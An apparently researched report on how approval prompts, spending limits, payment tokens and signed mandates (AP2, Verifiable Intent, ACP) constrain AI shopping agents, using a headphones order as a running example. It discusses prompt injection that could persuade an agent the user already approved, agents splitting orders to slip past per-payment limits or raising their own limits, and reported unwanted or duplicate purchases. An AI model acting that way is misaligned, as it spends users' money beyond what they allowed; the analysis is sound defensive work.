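If an agent skips 5% of approval prompts, the chance that it skips at least one over 20 purchases is about 64%. At 1% the chance is 18%, and at Operator's original 8% it is 81%. These figures assume that the misses are independent, which they probably aren't. An agent that doesn't recognise one shop's express checkout button may skip the prompt there every time, so the misses would be concentrated among that shop's customers.

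A skipped prompt does no harm if the order was correct. Suppose 5% of purchases skip the prompt and 10% of orders contain a mistake, independently. Then 0.5% of purchases are both wrong and unchecked, and the chance of at least one such purchase among 20 is about 10%. But if the user never asked the agent to buy anything, every skipped prompt leads to an unwanted purchase.

Prompt injection is another weakness when the model decides when to ask for approval. OpenAI counts confirmations among its defences against planted instructions, but text that can change what an agent buys might also convince it that the user has already agreed. A block outside the model avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the model reads a page. In OpenAI's tests, the o3 version's susceptibility to prompt injection was 20% without the separate monitor that watches for such attacks, down from 23% for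 its predecessor.

### Reuters' gift list

Reuters tried Muse between 9 and 20 November 2026 (*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). It gave the agent $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives, with delivery by 23 November. Muse asked about the recipients, made suggestions and asked for approval before completing purchases. It bought several items, some of which arrived in time, but retailers' bot defences blocked other purchases.

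The trial shows that the prompts worked in ordinary use, but it was too small to detect occasional failures. An agent that skipped 5% of its prompts would still have a 77% chance of showing every prompt across five purchases.

An agent that switches shops after a failed order would test any approval system. After three failed attempts to buy a $25.99 skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, Muse bought from its rival Sephora instead. Ulta said its security systems had blocked some of Muse's requests, but Meta disputed that Ulta was blocking the agent. A different shop may have a different price, delivery date or return policy, so approval of an order from Ulta shouldn't carry over to Sephora. If one of the Ulta orders had gone through despite appearing to fail, the Sephora purchase would also have been a duplicate.

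An approval prompt also doesn't show the user what the agent left out. When Reuters asked for athletic shoes, Muse set itself a $60 limit to stay within the overall budget and suggested only Skechers. It offered Nike and Adidas after Reuters prompted it to raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. A user who saw only the final order would have had no reason to object.

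### What the prompt has to show

To judge an order, a user needs to see the item and its important features, the quantity, the seller, the final total, any later charges and the return terms. ChatGPT Wallet shows the merchant, the items, the total and the selected card, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. That list doesn't include renewals or returns. If the wallet's screen also leaves out renewals, a user could approve a $0 trial without learning that it becomes a $15 monthly subscription.

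In its developer documentation, OpenAI tells merchants that sell through their own apps inside ChatGPT to supply more detail: each item and quantity, the subtotal, tax, discounts, fees and total, and links to legal terms such as the refund policy. But for a non-returnable product, a link is a poor substitute for the words "no returns", because many users won't open it.

It also matters where a prompt gets its information. Operator understated the total of the egg order by almost $12, so a prompt showing Operator's figure would have misled Fowler. It's safer to use the shop's numbers. In the checkout for merchants' apps, the totals must match the merchant's own calculations, so the model can't get them wrong. But a dishonest seller can still describe wired headphones as wireless.

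A correct price can also go out of date. Winther told Inside Retail that the Black Friday prices and stock Muse finds are a snapshot from the time of the search, and that delivery costs depend on the product and the postcode. The prompt therefore has to come after the shop calculates the final total, and the agent should have to ask for approval again if that total rises.

Approving an order doesn't guarantee that it goes through, either. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI tells users to check the retailer's confirmation. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, points out that merchants' fraud filters may still block a payment the user has approved. A user who approves an order and hears nothing, like an agent after a timeout, may not know whether it was placed, and approving it again could create a duplicate order.

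### Do people read what they approve?

It is unclear how often people approve an agent's purchases without reading the details. Reuters' reporters were looking for problems, so their trial doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The face scan in ChatGPT Wallet is good evidence that the right person approved the purchase, but that person may have read only the total or nothing at all.

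People may approve purchases by habit because most of the orders they are shown are correct. If one order in 20 is wrong, someone who approves everything unread still gets what they wanted 19 times out of 20, and may not discover the bad order until the parcel arrives. If the agent improves to one bad order in 200, reading the prompts seems even more pointless. Better agents could therefore make users worse at catching the remaining mistakes, though there would be fewer of them.

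The closest evidence comes from Cuvin and colleagues' test of deceptive page designs. Preselected extras got past the human participants more than half the time, even though they were doing the shopping themselves. An approval prompt that lists a warranty on its own line should make the warranty easier to spot. But someone who has handed the task to an agent may be paying less attention than the participants were. The test also didn't measure whether people come to approve prompts out of habit, which would require following the same people over many approvals.

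People often say they want to be asked for approval, as participants did in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment. But those participants had nothing else to do while making each judgment, so the experiment doesn't show that they would read a prompt carefully while cooking or riding a train.

A prompt could be easier to read if it compared the order with the request. For the headphones, it might show "wireless" and "under $150" next to the product's actual connection type and the final total. The comparison would be most reliable for the price, which ordinary software can check. An agent that mistook a wired pair for a wireless one when adding it to the cart would probably repeat the error in the prompt, unless the connection type came from the shop's own data.

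A second AI could also review the order, since boredom wouldn't affect its reviews. But in Anthropic's shop experiment, the manager agent was a weak check on the agent it supervised.

### The headphones order

The table shows how each design would handle the order for wireless headphones under $150, assuming the external block covers every way the agent can pay.

| Failure | If the model decides when to ask | If software blocks payment | What the user must notice |
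|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong item, $129 | It usually asks, but may call the pair wireless | The prompt always appears | The word "wired", if the prompt includes it |
| Overspend, $171 | It may ask while the price still reads $149 | The prompt appears, but helps only if it shows the final total | A total above $150 |
| Duplicate, $278 | It may treat the retry as part of the first approval | A second payment needs a second approval | That the first payment went through |
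| No order, $139 | It may think that the request already allows a purchase | The payment waits for an answer | That there is a purchase at all |

The external block helps most with the last failure. A user who asked for a comparison and gets a request to pay $139 can tell that something is wrong without studying the details. In the formula, *d* and *n* are both close to 100%, so stopping the purchase depends almost entirely on whether the prompt appears.

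When the agent picks the wrong item, the block adds little to a model that already requests approval nearly every time, and whether the purchase is stopped depends mostly on how closely the user reads the prompt. Duplicate purchases are the hardest case, because the second prompt can be accurate in every detail and still mislead a user who believes, as the journalist in Santa Monica did, that the first payment failed. A line such as "You approved the same item four minutes ago" would help, and the wallet could add it from its own records without relying on the agent.

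With a standing approval, the agent is unlikely to buy a wired pair by mistake if the user chose a particular pair and set a price limit of $150. It can still overspend if the limit leaves out shipping, and it will buy the pair even if the user has already bought one elsewhere. No prompt appears before the purchase, so the user has to remember to cancel the approval.

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

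Whether a prompt is worth the time it takes to read depends mainly on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose one order in 50 goes wrong, a bad order costs $20 to put right, and the user catches half of the errors. Each prompt then saves 20 cents on average. If it takes 20 seconds to read, that is equivalent to earning $36 an hour, which only some people would consider worthwhile. For a $300 booking with no refund, the same 20 seconds would save $3 on average.

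OpenAI used similar reasoning in Operator's rules, which sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Purchases required confirmation, while Operator was supposed to refuse the riskiest tasks, such as banking transactions and stock trades. In an artificial test set, it refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse.

For shopping, this would mean skipping the prompt for a cheap, returnable product that the user has bought from the same shop before, and asking about new sellers, subscriptions and anything non-returnable. Such rules are hard to apply, since they also made the models in Shimizu and colleagues' test too cautious at times. Ordinary software could apply some of them more consistently because it can check an amount or a seller's name, though it can't tell whether a pair of headphones suits the user.

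The companies plan to reduce the number of prompts. In June, Visa and OpenAI announced that users would be able to set their own approval requirements, Axios reports. According to The Paypers, the advance approvals that OpenAI plans for ChatGPT Wallet could also be limited to a product category, and would have additional safeguards based on biometric checks and records of what the user authorized. Once advance approvals are available, the wallet will work more like Amazon's automatic buying, and the user's protection will depend on how narrow the approval is.

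Users can get much of the benefit of a shopping agent without letting it pay. In *Muse may be great at 11.11 shopping*, Tee describes using Muse for two weeks to make shopping lists, compare prices and watch for discounts, but she still wouldn't give it her credit card. Searching and comparing usually take far longer than paying, so an agent that stops before checkout still saves most of the time. The main exception is a brief sale. If the price drops overnight, an agent that needs approval has to wait until the user wakes up, and the item may have sold out by then.

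## How far do spending limits and restricted payment credentials limit the loss?

A spending limit works without the user's attention, whereas an approval prompt helps only if the user reads it. But the limit relies on much less information, because the company that enforces it sees just an amount, a shop and a time.

### What each restriction checks

When a shop requests payment, the bank that issued the card, the card network, or a payment company such as Stripe checks the request against rules set in advance.

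| Restriction | What the company checks | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per payment | The size of this payment | Any number of smaller payments |
| Total per period | This payment plus the earlier ones | Bad purchases within the remaining budget |
| Merchant | Which shop is asking for money | Anything that shop sells |
| Category | What kind of business the shop is | Any product from that kind of shop |
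| Expiry | The date and time | A bad purchase before the deadline |
| Single use | Whether the card has already paid for something | One bad purchase |

Businesses can easily leave a gap between these rules. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* describes the restrictions that businesses can put on cards they issue through Stripe. A limit on one category doesn't affect the others. If a business sets a $150 limit for electronics shops and nothing else, its agent can still buy a $900 sofa unless the business also blocks furniture shops. If the business sets no limit at all, Stripe applies a default limit of $500 a day, which allows up to $15,000 over 30 days.

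### What a $150 limit does to the headphones order

| Failure | $150 per payment | $150 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item, $129 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Overspend, $171 | Declined | Declined |
| Duplicate, two charges of $139 | Both allowed | Second charge declined |
| No order, $139 | Allowed | Allowed |

The total limit stops the second pair because only $11 of the $150 is left. If the agent put both pairs in one cart, the single $278 charge would exceed either limit.

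If the enforcing company checks every charge, a limit of *L* on each payment still allows *n* payments to cost the user up to *n* × *L*. A total limit of *T* caps the cost at *T*, however many payments the agent makes. For example, an agent that wrongly believes its order keeps failing might buy the $139 headphones ten times. The per-payment limit would allow all ten charges, or $1,390, while the total limit would allow only the first.

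A total limit usually applies to a period, so the user can lose up to *T* in each period. Purchases made minutes apart can fall in different periods. Stripe's daily limits restart at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. With a $150 daily limit, an agent there could buy one pair at 6:55 p.m. and a duplicate at 7:05 p.m.

Neither kind of limit stops the purchase of the wired pair or the one nobody requested, because both look like ordinary payments under $150. To prevent the unrequested purchase, the user has to withhold a usable card from the agent until there is something to buy.

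### A limit in the prompt is weaker

A user can also tell the agent not to spend more than $150. The AI assistant company Vellum suggests naming a limit in *Key Concepts*, with example requests such as ordering printer paper for "up to $45". It says the assistant won't ask for more than the amount the user names.

Agents probably stay within the user's spending limit most of the time, since models rarely pay a price that is visibly above it. But an agent may not have the final total, or may have lost the limit when it summarised a long session.

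A card issuer enforces a spending limit by comparing two numbers in ordinary software, so neither text on a web page nor a long conversation can change the result. But if the shopping agent can also create a new card or raise its own limit, the limit depends on the model's judgment again. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* explains that businesses with the right access can have an agent create cards, and that businesses can change a card's limits at any time.

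A spending limit in the prompt is still useful alongside an enforced one because it affects what the agent looks for. Without it, the agent might choose a $200 item that exceeds the enforced limit, have the payment declined, and return with nothing.

### Stripe's payment tokens

A Shared Payment Token lets a seller charge a customer's stored card without seeing the card number. It restricts the payment to one seller and a maximum amount, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* lists an expiry date as an optional setting.

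Stripe tracks how much a seller has collected with a token and deactivates the token when the total reaches the maximum, according to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*. The maximum therefore applies to all charges combined. If a seller tried to collect $139 twice on a token with a $150 maximum, the second attempt should fail.

The token protects the user from a seller who charges more than the agreed price, but it does little when the agent itself agrees to pay too much, because the agent sets the token's maximum, normally to match the transaction total. If the agent has overlooked a warranty in the cart, it may create a token for the full $171, and Stripe will enforce that limit.

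The count also covers only one token, so an agent that creates a second token for a retry gets a second allowance. To prevent this, the user needs a limit that covers every credential the agent can obtain. Stripe lets businesses that issue cards set such a limit across all of a cardholder's cards.

### Link's wallet for agents

Link, Stripe's payment wallet for consumers, combines an approval prompt with a restricted credential. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes the process:

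1. The agent sends a request that states the amount, the seller and the reason for the purchase.
2. The user approves or declines it on Link's website or in its app.
3. If the user approves, Link gives the agent a payment credential that works once.
4. If the checkout then adds shipping or tax, the agent has to ask the user to approve the higher amount.

Limiting each payment to the amount the user approved would handle the overspend well. If the user approves $149 and the total rises to $171, the agent needs a second approval. An agent could avoid the second approval by asking for $200 at the start, but the user would see that amount.

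The purchase of the wired pair would still go through. Link tells users that they approve only the proposed amount and are responsible for what the agent buys, even if it differs from the product they first saw.

Duplicate purchases are less likely with Link but still possible. The agent can't use a virtual card from Link twice, and if it repeats a request with the same idempotency key, Link returns the original request instead of creating another. But if the agent treats an order as failed, it can send a new request with a new key, and the user may approve that one too. Link advises users to check the shop's order history and contact support before approving another request for the same purchase.

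It is less clear whether Link users can set their own budget. Hill's launch post for the wallet, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, says that users must review every request and that Link plans to add spending limits later. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises the option to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest", but that page asks visitors to join a waiting list. Link does apply a limit that depends on the agent and the user's purchase behaviour. It resets daily, and the user can't raise it. This may limit the loss, but Link sets the amount without knowing how much the user can afford to lose.

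### Visa's and Mastercard's tokens

Visa can check an agent's payment before it reaches the bank. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, users can preset dollar limits and merchant categories, and Visa loads these settings into its payment network, VisaNet.

In Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), the agent first registers an instruction describing what the customer wants to buy. This instruction must include a description, an expiry time and a "decline threshold", which is an amount in a stated currency. A preferred merchant, a quantity and a schedule for repeat payments are optional. A valid instruction for the headphones could therefore set a $150 threshold and a Friday expiry without specifying the shop or the number of pairs.

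The agent must later name the merchant and the total to get the card details, which lets Visa compare that total with the threshold. The agent doesn't have to list the products. It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each payment or to the combined total of payments under one instruction. If it applies to each payment, it might not stop a duplicate purchase.

Basis Theory, which stores card data for other businesses, offers agent payments with both Visa and Mastercard, though Mastercard support is open only to businesses on a limited waitlist. Its *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* describes a single-use credential with a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry date. These are the restrictions in Basis Theory's service, and Mastercard may offer others elsewhere.

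Basis Theory has no interface that lets a business look up what an agent has spent with a credential. An app that limits a user to $300 a month across several purchases would have to keep its own running total.

### Separate cards and prepaid balances

A business can also give its agent a virtual card, which is a card number without a physical card. Mercury's *Agent cards* describes one that works at any online shop that accepts Mastercard, with a spending limit that the owner sets.

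Stripe's version allows a more precise check. Before each payment, Stripe can send the business's own software the amount, the merchant's name and any notes the business attached to the card, such as an order number. The software could then decline a second payment for the same order even if the budget would cover it. By default, the software has two seconds to respond before Stripe applies the card's ordinary rules, so those rules need to be strict enough to work on their own.

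Businesses have had similar tools for employees' cards. Visa's *Getting Started* lists commercial card rules based on spending, merchant category, location and business hours. A rule limiting purchases to business hours could stop an agent from buying at night, when nobody would see an alert.

For an ordinary consumer, the simplest total limit is an account with little money in it. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, recommends a separate checking account with a limited balance, according to Kiplinger. A prepaid card works the same way, and Visa accepts eligible prepaid cards for its agent payments. If the account holds $150, the agent normally can't spend more than that, as long as the bank doesn't allow overdrafts and the user hasn't turned on automatic top-ups. Unlike a monthly limit, the balance doesn't reset each month.

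### How charges get past a limit

**The final amount can be higher than the one the issuer checked.** Stripe gives the example of a business that gets authorization for $75 and then collects $92. Tips and fees can also push a payment over the limit after authorization. If a shop got approval for $149 and collected $171 when it shipped the headphones, a $150 limit that applies only at authorization would not stop it, and the cardholder would have to notice and dispute the extra $22. Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens should avoid this problem because their maximum applies to the amount collected.

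**A spending limit can miss a second charge made seconds after the first.** Stripe may take up to 30 seconds to add a payment to the running total. If an agent orders again within that time, two $139 charges could both pass a $150 daily limit. A single-use card is safer in this case because the issuer doesn't need an up-to-date total to refuse the second payment.

**Subscriptions can use up the budget slowly.** Lago's *Shared payment tokens* explains that businesses using its billing software can attach a Shared Payment Token to a customer and have later invoices charged to it automatically. Stripe rejects a payment once the token expires or reaches its limit, but a $150 token could cover ten monthly renewals at $15 before reaching that limit. A reference page for Stripe's Ruby library lists a setting that resets a token's allowance at regular intervals. With a monthly reset and no expiry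 date, the renewals could continue indefinitely. A single-use card should block the first renewal, but a declined payment doesn't cancel a subscription, and the user may still owe the money.

An agent can get around a per-payment limit by splitting an order. If the issuer declines a $171 payment, the agent might buy the headphones for $149 and then the warranty for $22. A $150 limit on each payment would allow both charges, but the same limit on total spending would block the warranty.

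Stripe converts a foreign amount into the card's currency before it checks the limit, but the exchange rate can change before the payment settles. A purchase that costs $149.50 when Stripe checks the limit could end up costing $152. If the user's bank charges a 3% foreign transaction fee, that would add about $4.50.

**The agent may have another way to pay.** A limit on a virtual card doesn't stop the agent from charging the user's main card if a shop has that card on file, as one did in Operator's egg order. Before relying on a limit, a user should remove saved cards from any shop account the agent can use.

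### Why people set limits too high

A limit that is too tight blocks purchases the user wants. With 8% sales tax, a $139 pair costs $150.12, so a $150 limit would block it. The user might raise the limit to $175 to leave room for tax and delivery, but that would also allow the $171 order with the warranty.

The problem is worse when one limit has to cover many kinds of purchase. If a family's grocery orders range from $60 to $220, the limit must be at least $220 per payment to avoid blocking any of them. That would allow all four of the failed headphones orders, including the duplicate, because it consists of two separate $139 charges. A monthly budget has the same weakness. If the family allows $1,000 a month and usually spends $800, an unwanted purchase on the first day could use the whole budget, and the issuer would then decline the groceries.

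A credential for one purchase can have a much tighter limit because it only has to fit that purchase, but the user has to spend time setting or approving a new amount for every order. If the agent chooses the amount instead, the limit is only as accurate as the agent's estimate.

### Is there evidence that limits reduce losses?

Most of the evidence is documentation, which explains how a limit should work but not how much money it saves. According to BetaNews' *Visa says AI agents will complete shopping purchases for you in 2026*, Visa has completed hundreds of agent purchases on live systems, within preset controls. But the article doesn't give the number of payments the controls blocked, how many of the blocked payments the user wanted, or how many unwanted purchases got through. It is unclear whether any card issuer has published these figures.

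A useful trial would give similar users and agents different spending limits, then compare unwanted spending and wrongly declined orders. The closest experiments so far gave agents a budget but weren't designed to compare limits. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, some models lost all their fake money to scams under certain attacks. A limit on total spending would have capped those losses, but the agents could still have lost the full amount allowed.

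A per-payment limit doesn't cap total spending. Claudius, the AI agent running the Wall Street Journal's vending machine, had a limit of $80 per purchase, so thirteen purchases could cost $1,040 without breaking it. The shop lost more than $1,000, but partly for other reasons, so we can't tell how much a firm total limit would have saved.

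## What does a signed payment mandate record, and who checks it?

A signed mandate can record which products an agent may buy as well as how much it may spend. A $150 spending limit alone would not stop the agent from buying wired headphones instead of wireless ones. The shop and the payment companies check the order against the mandate before they take the money. Google announced its design, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), on 16 September 2025, and an industry standards body is now building on it.

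### Hashes and signatures

Mandates rely on two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short code. The same document always gives the same code, but changing a price in it from $149 to $171 gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same code. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs the document with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that exactly this document was signed with the private key. A valid signature doesn't show that the document is accurate or that the signer read it.

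### Two mandates and five roles

*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate in AP2. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. The company that holds the user's card details checks it, as do the merchant's payment processor and, in some cases, the card network.

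Either mandate can be open or closed. Before a cart exists, an open mandate states limits such as a maximum price and a list of acceptable products. A closed mandate authorizes one finished cart and one amount. Every purchase needs a pair of closed mandates, but the user has to sign open mandates only if the agent will buy while the user is away.

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, fills the cart and drafts the mandates |
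| Merchant | Signs the finished checkout and verifies the Checkout Mandate |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token |
| Payment processor | Verifies that the payment belongs to this checkout, then processes it |
| Trusted surface, such as a screen in a banking app | Shows the mandates to the user and obtains approval |

The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every party must run its checks in ordinary software. AP2 assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so its rules treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker.

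One company can fill several of these roles. If the company that makes the agent also runs the trusted surface and the wallet, the only outside checks come from the merchant, its processor and the card network.

Articles from 2025 describe an earlier set of documents. In version 0.1, an Intent Mandate recorded the user's request, a Cart Mandate recorded the exact item and price, and a Payment Mandate covered the payment. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* gives the example of a user who wants an agent to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. The Intent Mandate contained the price limit and the timing, and the agent generated the Cart Mandate when it found tickets.

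Version 0.2 replaced this set in April 2026. The closed Checkout Mandate now does roughly what the Cart Mandate did, and the two open mandates replace the Intent Mandate. The technical format also changed, according to FARIGATE, whose software verifies agents' payments. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents purchases made while the user is absent as new in version 0.2, although Google had described the idea at the 2025 launch.

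### A purchase with the user present

Suppose the agent has found a $139 pair of headphones and the user is looking at their phone. Under version 0.2, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills the cart. The merchant writes up the checkout, with the items and the total, and signs it with the merchant's key.
2. The agent chooses one of the user's cards and drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate.
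3. The trusted surface shows both to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them with the user's key.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies the signature and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant verifies the mandate and compares it with the current cart.
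6. The processor verifies that the Payment Mandate belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
7. The merchant signs a receipt for the checkout and the processor signs one for the payment.

A single hash ties the payment to the cart:

h = SHA-256(C)

Here *C* is the checkout as the merchant signed it, and SHA-256 is AP2's default hash function. Both closed mandates contain *h*. If the merchant adds a warranty after the user has approved, it has to sign a new checkout with a different hash, so the user's approval no longer matches. Likewise, someone who stole the Payment Mandate couldn't use it to pay for another cart.

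The hash also keeps the cart private. The credential provider receives *h* but doesn't need to see which headphones the user bought. If *h* depended only on the cart's contents, the credential provider could hash every likely cart from the shop until it found a match. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires the merchant to use a signature that includes a random element, which prevents this guessing.

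AP2 allows the "user's key" in step 3 to belong to either the user or the company that provides the agent. In the first arrangement, an outside issuer that the merchant trusts gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with its key. In the second, the company signs with its own key after the user approves on the company's screen. The second is simpler to set up, but a merchant or bank must then rely on the company's claim that the user agreed.

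### A purchase with the user absent

If the user will be away when the agent buys, they sign limits instead of a cart:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows them to the user, gets approval and signs them with the user's key. Each one contains the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it, and the Payment Mandate contains the hash of the Checkout Mandate. The user can now leave.
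3. The agent fills a cart that it believes fits the limits, and the merchant signs the checkout.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. They contain the hash of that checkout, and each one also contains the hash of the open mandate it relies on.
5. The credential provider receives both Payment Mandates, verifies the signatures, and compares the amount, the merchant and the card with the user's limits. If everything fits, it returns a payment token.
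6. The merchant receives the token and both Checkout Mandates, and compares the cart with the user's list of products and shops.
7. The processor verifies that the mandates and the checkout belong together. The merchant and the processor sign receipts, as before.

| Document | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Nobody, because there are none | User, or the agent's provider |
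| Closed mandates | User, or the agent's provider | Agent |
| Receipts | Merchant and processor | Merchant and processor |

For the agent's signature in step 4, AP2 suggests letting ordinary software hold the agent's key and verify each closed mandate before signing it, so the signature doesn't have to depend on the language model's judgment.

A merchant that isn't sure an order meets the user's conditions can require the user to confirm the final cart before going ahead. The purchase then continues as if the user had been present from the start. This is safer, but a user who is asleep may not confirm before the headphones sell out.

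### The headphones order as an open mandate

Suppose the user asks for wireless headphones under $150 by Friday and doesn't want to approve the final cart. The agent has found three wireless pairs at two shops. Written in plain words, with invented shops and product codes, the two open mandates might contain the following:

| Mandate | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | Shop A, Shop B |
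| Checkout | Acceptable items | HP-201, HP-305 or HP-417 |
| Checkout | Quantity | 1 |
| Payment | Amount | No more than $150 |
| Payment | Allowed payees | Shop A, Shop B |
| Payment | Allowed card | The card ending in 4242 |
| Payment | Linked Checkout Mandate | Its hash |
| Both | Agent's public key | The key of this agent |
| Both | Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. |

The merchant or the credential provider could then reject several of the failures:

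| Failure | Who could reject it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong item, $129 | Merchant | The wired pair's code isn't on the list |
| Overspend, $171 | Credential provider, and the merchant if the warranty is a separate item | The total is above $150, and nobody authorized a warranty |
| Duplicate in one cart, $278 | Merchant and credential provider | The quantity is 2 and the total is above $150 |
| Duplicate in two orders of $139 | Credential provider, but AP2 doesn't require it to | Each order meets the limits on its own |
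| No order, $139 | Merchant and credential provider | There is no mandate to verify |

The item list can block some purchases that a spending limit would allow. A $129 wireless pair with a $15 warranty costs $144, which is within a $150 limit. The merchant still has to reject the cart, because AP2 requires every item to match an entry on the user's list. But shipping may appear only in the total, so the credential provider would allow a $10 delivery charge as long as the order total stays within $150.

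Separate duplicate orders are harder to stop. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt, but this rule mainly binds the agent's own software. The credential provider may or may not reject the second request. If the agent follows the rule, a timeout can't lead to two pairs of headphones, because the agent has no rejection and has to wait. But if the first order never reached the shop, the user may get no headphones.

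The last row applies only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent logged in to a shop with a saved card, as Operator was when it bought the eggs, doesn't need a mandate unless the shop requires one. An old mandate could also still be valid when the user asks only for a comparison. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task, and the mandate in its worked example lasts an hour, but a mandate to buy when a price drops might have to last weeks.

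A mandate can also cover repeat purchases. The user might allow one order of coffee a month, at most 12 times, with a total budget of $300. The verifier then has to track earlier purchases, as a card issuer does for a monthly limit.

Even a simple spending limit works only if everyone reads the amount in the same unit. AP2 defines the amount field in whole cents, so a $150 limit is written as 15000, but the example directly below the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. Software that read 15000 as dollars would allow a $15,000 purchase.

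### Who checks that the headphones are wireless?

This mandate does not contain the word "wireless". The version 0.2 documentation defines only two constraints for the Checkout Mandate: the allowed merchants and the list of items with their quantities. It therefore protects the user from buying a wired pair only if every code on the list belongs to a wireless pair.

The agent draws up that list. If it mistakes wired headphones for wireless ones, it lists the wrong code, the user signs the list, and the merchant correctly accepts the order. Each item also has a title that the user can read, but the merchant's software matches only the code, so it would accept an item titled "Wireless headphones" with the code of a wired pair.

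AP2 lets developers define new kinds of constraint, so someone could add one for the connection type. They would have to specify what the field contains and how to test it, and merchants' software would have to support it. A merchant that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed, which protects the user but may block a correct order. Even a merchant that fully supports the constraint would be comparing the mandate with its own catalogue, which could be wrong.

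In one of the documentation's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The mandate can enforce the price and quantity, but the documentation defines no constraint for distance from the stage. The agent would need to list the codes of acceptable seats instead, if the ticket seller has already published them.

Google said at its 2026 developer conference that users would be able to set which products or brands an agent may buy, how much it may spend and under what conditions (Business Standard, *Not just Search, Google's AI shift reshapes online shopping experience too*, 2026). The published constraints have no field for brands, so Google would have to add one or list a brand's products instead.

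This makes open mandates most useful when the user has already chosen a product and is waiting for a lower price or new stock. If the request is vague, the agent has to make most of the decisions before it can write the mandate, and any mistake in those decisions becomes part of what the user signs.

### What remains for a dispute

After a purchase, the mandates and receipts show what the user or the agent signed, what the merchant offered, and what each company accepted. To use them as evidence, someone has to verify the signatures again, recalculate the hash of the checkout, and confirm that the receipts refer to these mandates.

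Suppose a wired pair arrives. If the signed checkout lists a wireless pair, the merchant either sent the wrong product or described it wrongly. If the checkout lists a wired pair that wasn't on the user's list, the merchant accepted an order it should have rejected. But if the wired pair was on the list, the record shows that the user approved it, whether or not they noticed. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) likewise says that AP2's records can show what information each party received, but that they don't help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

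The evidence is also split between companies. The credential provider, the card network and the processor can supply the Payment Mandate, which contains the amount and the merchant but not the product. To identify the product, a bank needs the Checkout Mandate, which only the merchant and the shopping agent are expected to have. The shared hash lets the bank confirm that the two mandates belong together. However, AP2 doesn't specify how the bank should request the Checkout Mandate or how long anyone has to keep it. It also leaves the card networks and others to decide who pays.

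### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed its Verifiable Intent format with Google and designed it to work with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes the format as a tamper-evident chain of credentials showing that an agent stayed within the scope a person delegated to it.

The chain has three layers, according to documentation for the Legal Context Protocol. The user's bank or another credential provider issues the first, which certifies the user's key. The user signs the second layer with that key, and it contains either the final purchase or the limits for a later one. If the user is absent, the agent signs a third layer for the purchase it makes. A dispute handler can follow the chain back from the agent's order to the user and then to the bank.

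This resembles the AP2 arrangement in which an outside issuer vouches for the user, so the bank doesn't have to rely on the agent company's claim that the user approved. The constraints similarly cover merchants, items, amounts, budgets and repeat payments, so the "wireless" requirement would again need a list of products or a new constraint.

If the user is present, Verifiable Intent confirms that they approved the cart and the purchase. If not, it gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, as The Paypers reports.

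### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe took a different approach with the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which they announced on 29 September 2025 along with Instant Checkout. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a research note that appears to be machine-written, describes ACP as connecting a chatbot directly to a merchant's checkout and to Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens. That description fits how Instant Checkout handled orders.

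When it launched, ACP had no equivalent of a user-signed mandate. Stripe's token restricted the seller and the amount, but not the products. In a dispute, the evidence would be the merchant's order record, OpenAI's record of the confirmation, and Stripe's record of the token and the charge. A bank would have to trust these companies to have kept accurate records.

| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | ACP at launch |
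|---|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A final cart, or limits | A final cart, or limits | A final cart |
| Who signs the approval | The user's key, or the agent company's | The user's key | Nobody; the user taps a button |
| Who signs if the user is absent | Agent | Agent | Not applicable |
| Main evidence for a dispute | Mandates and receipts | The chain from bank to user to agent | Company records |

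The difference between OpenAI's record and a signed mandate matters less when a person confirms every order, because both would show the final cart. If an agent buys alone without a signed record of the user's limits, the user and the company could disagree about what the user had allowed, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

### Who governs the standards

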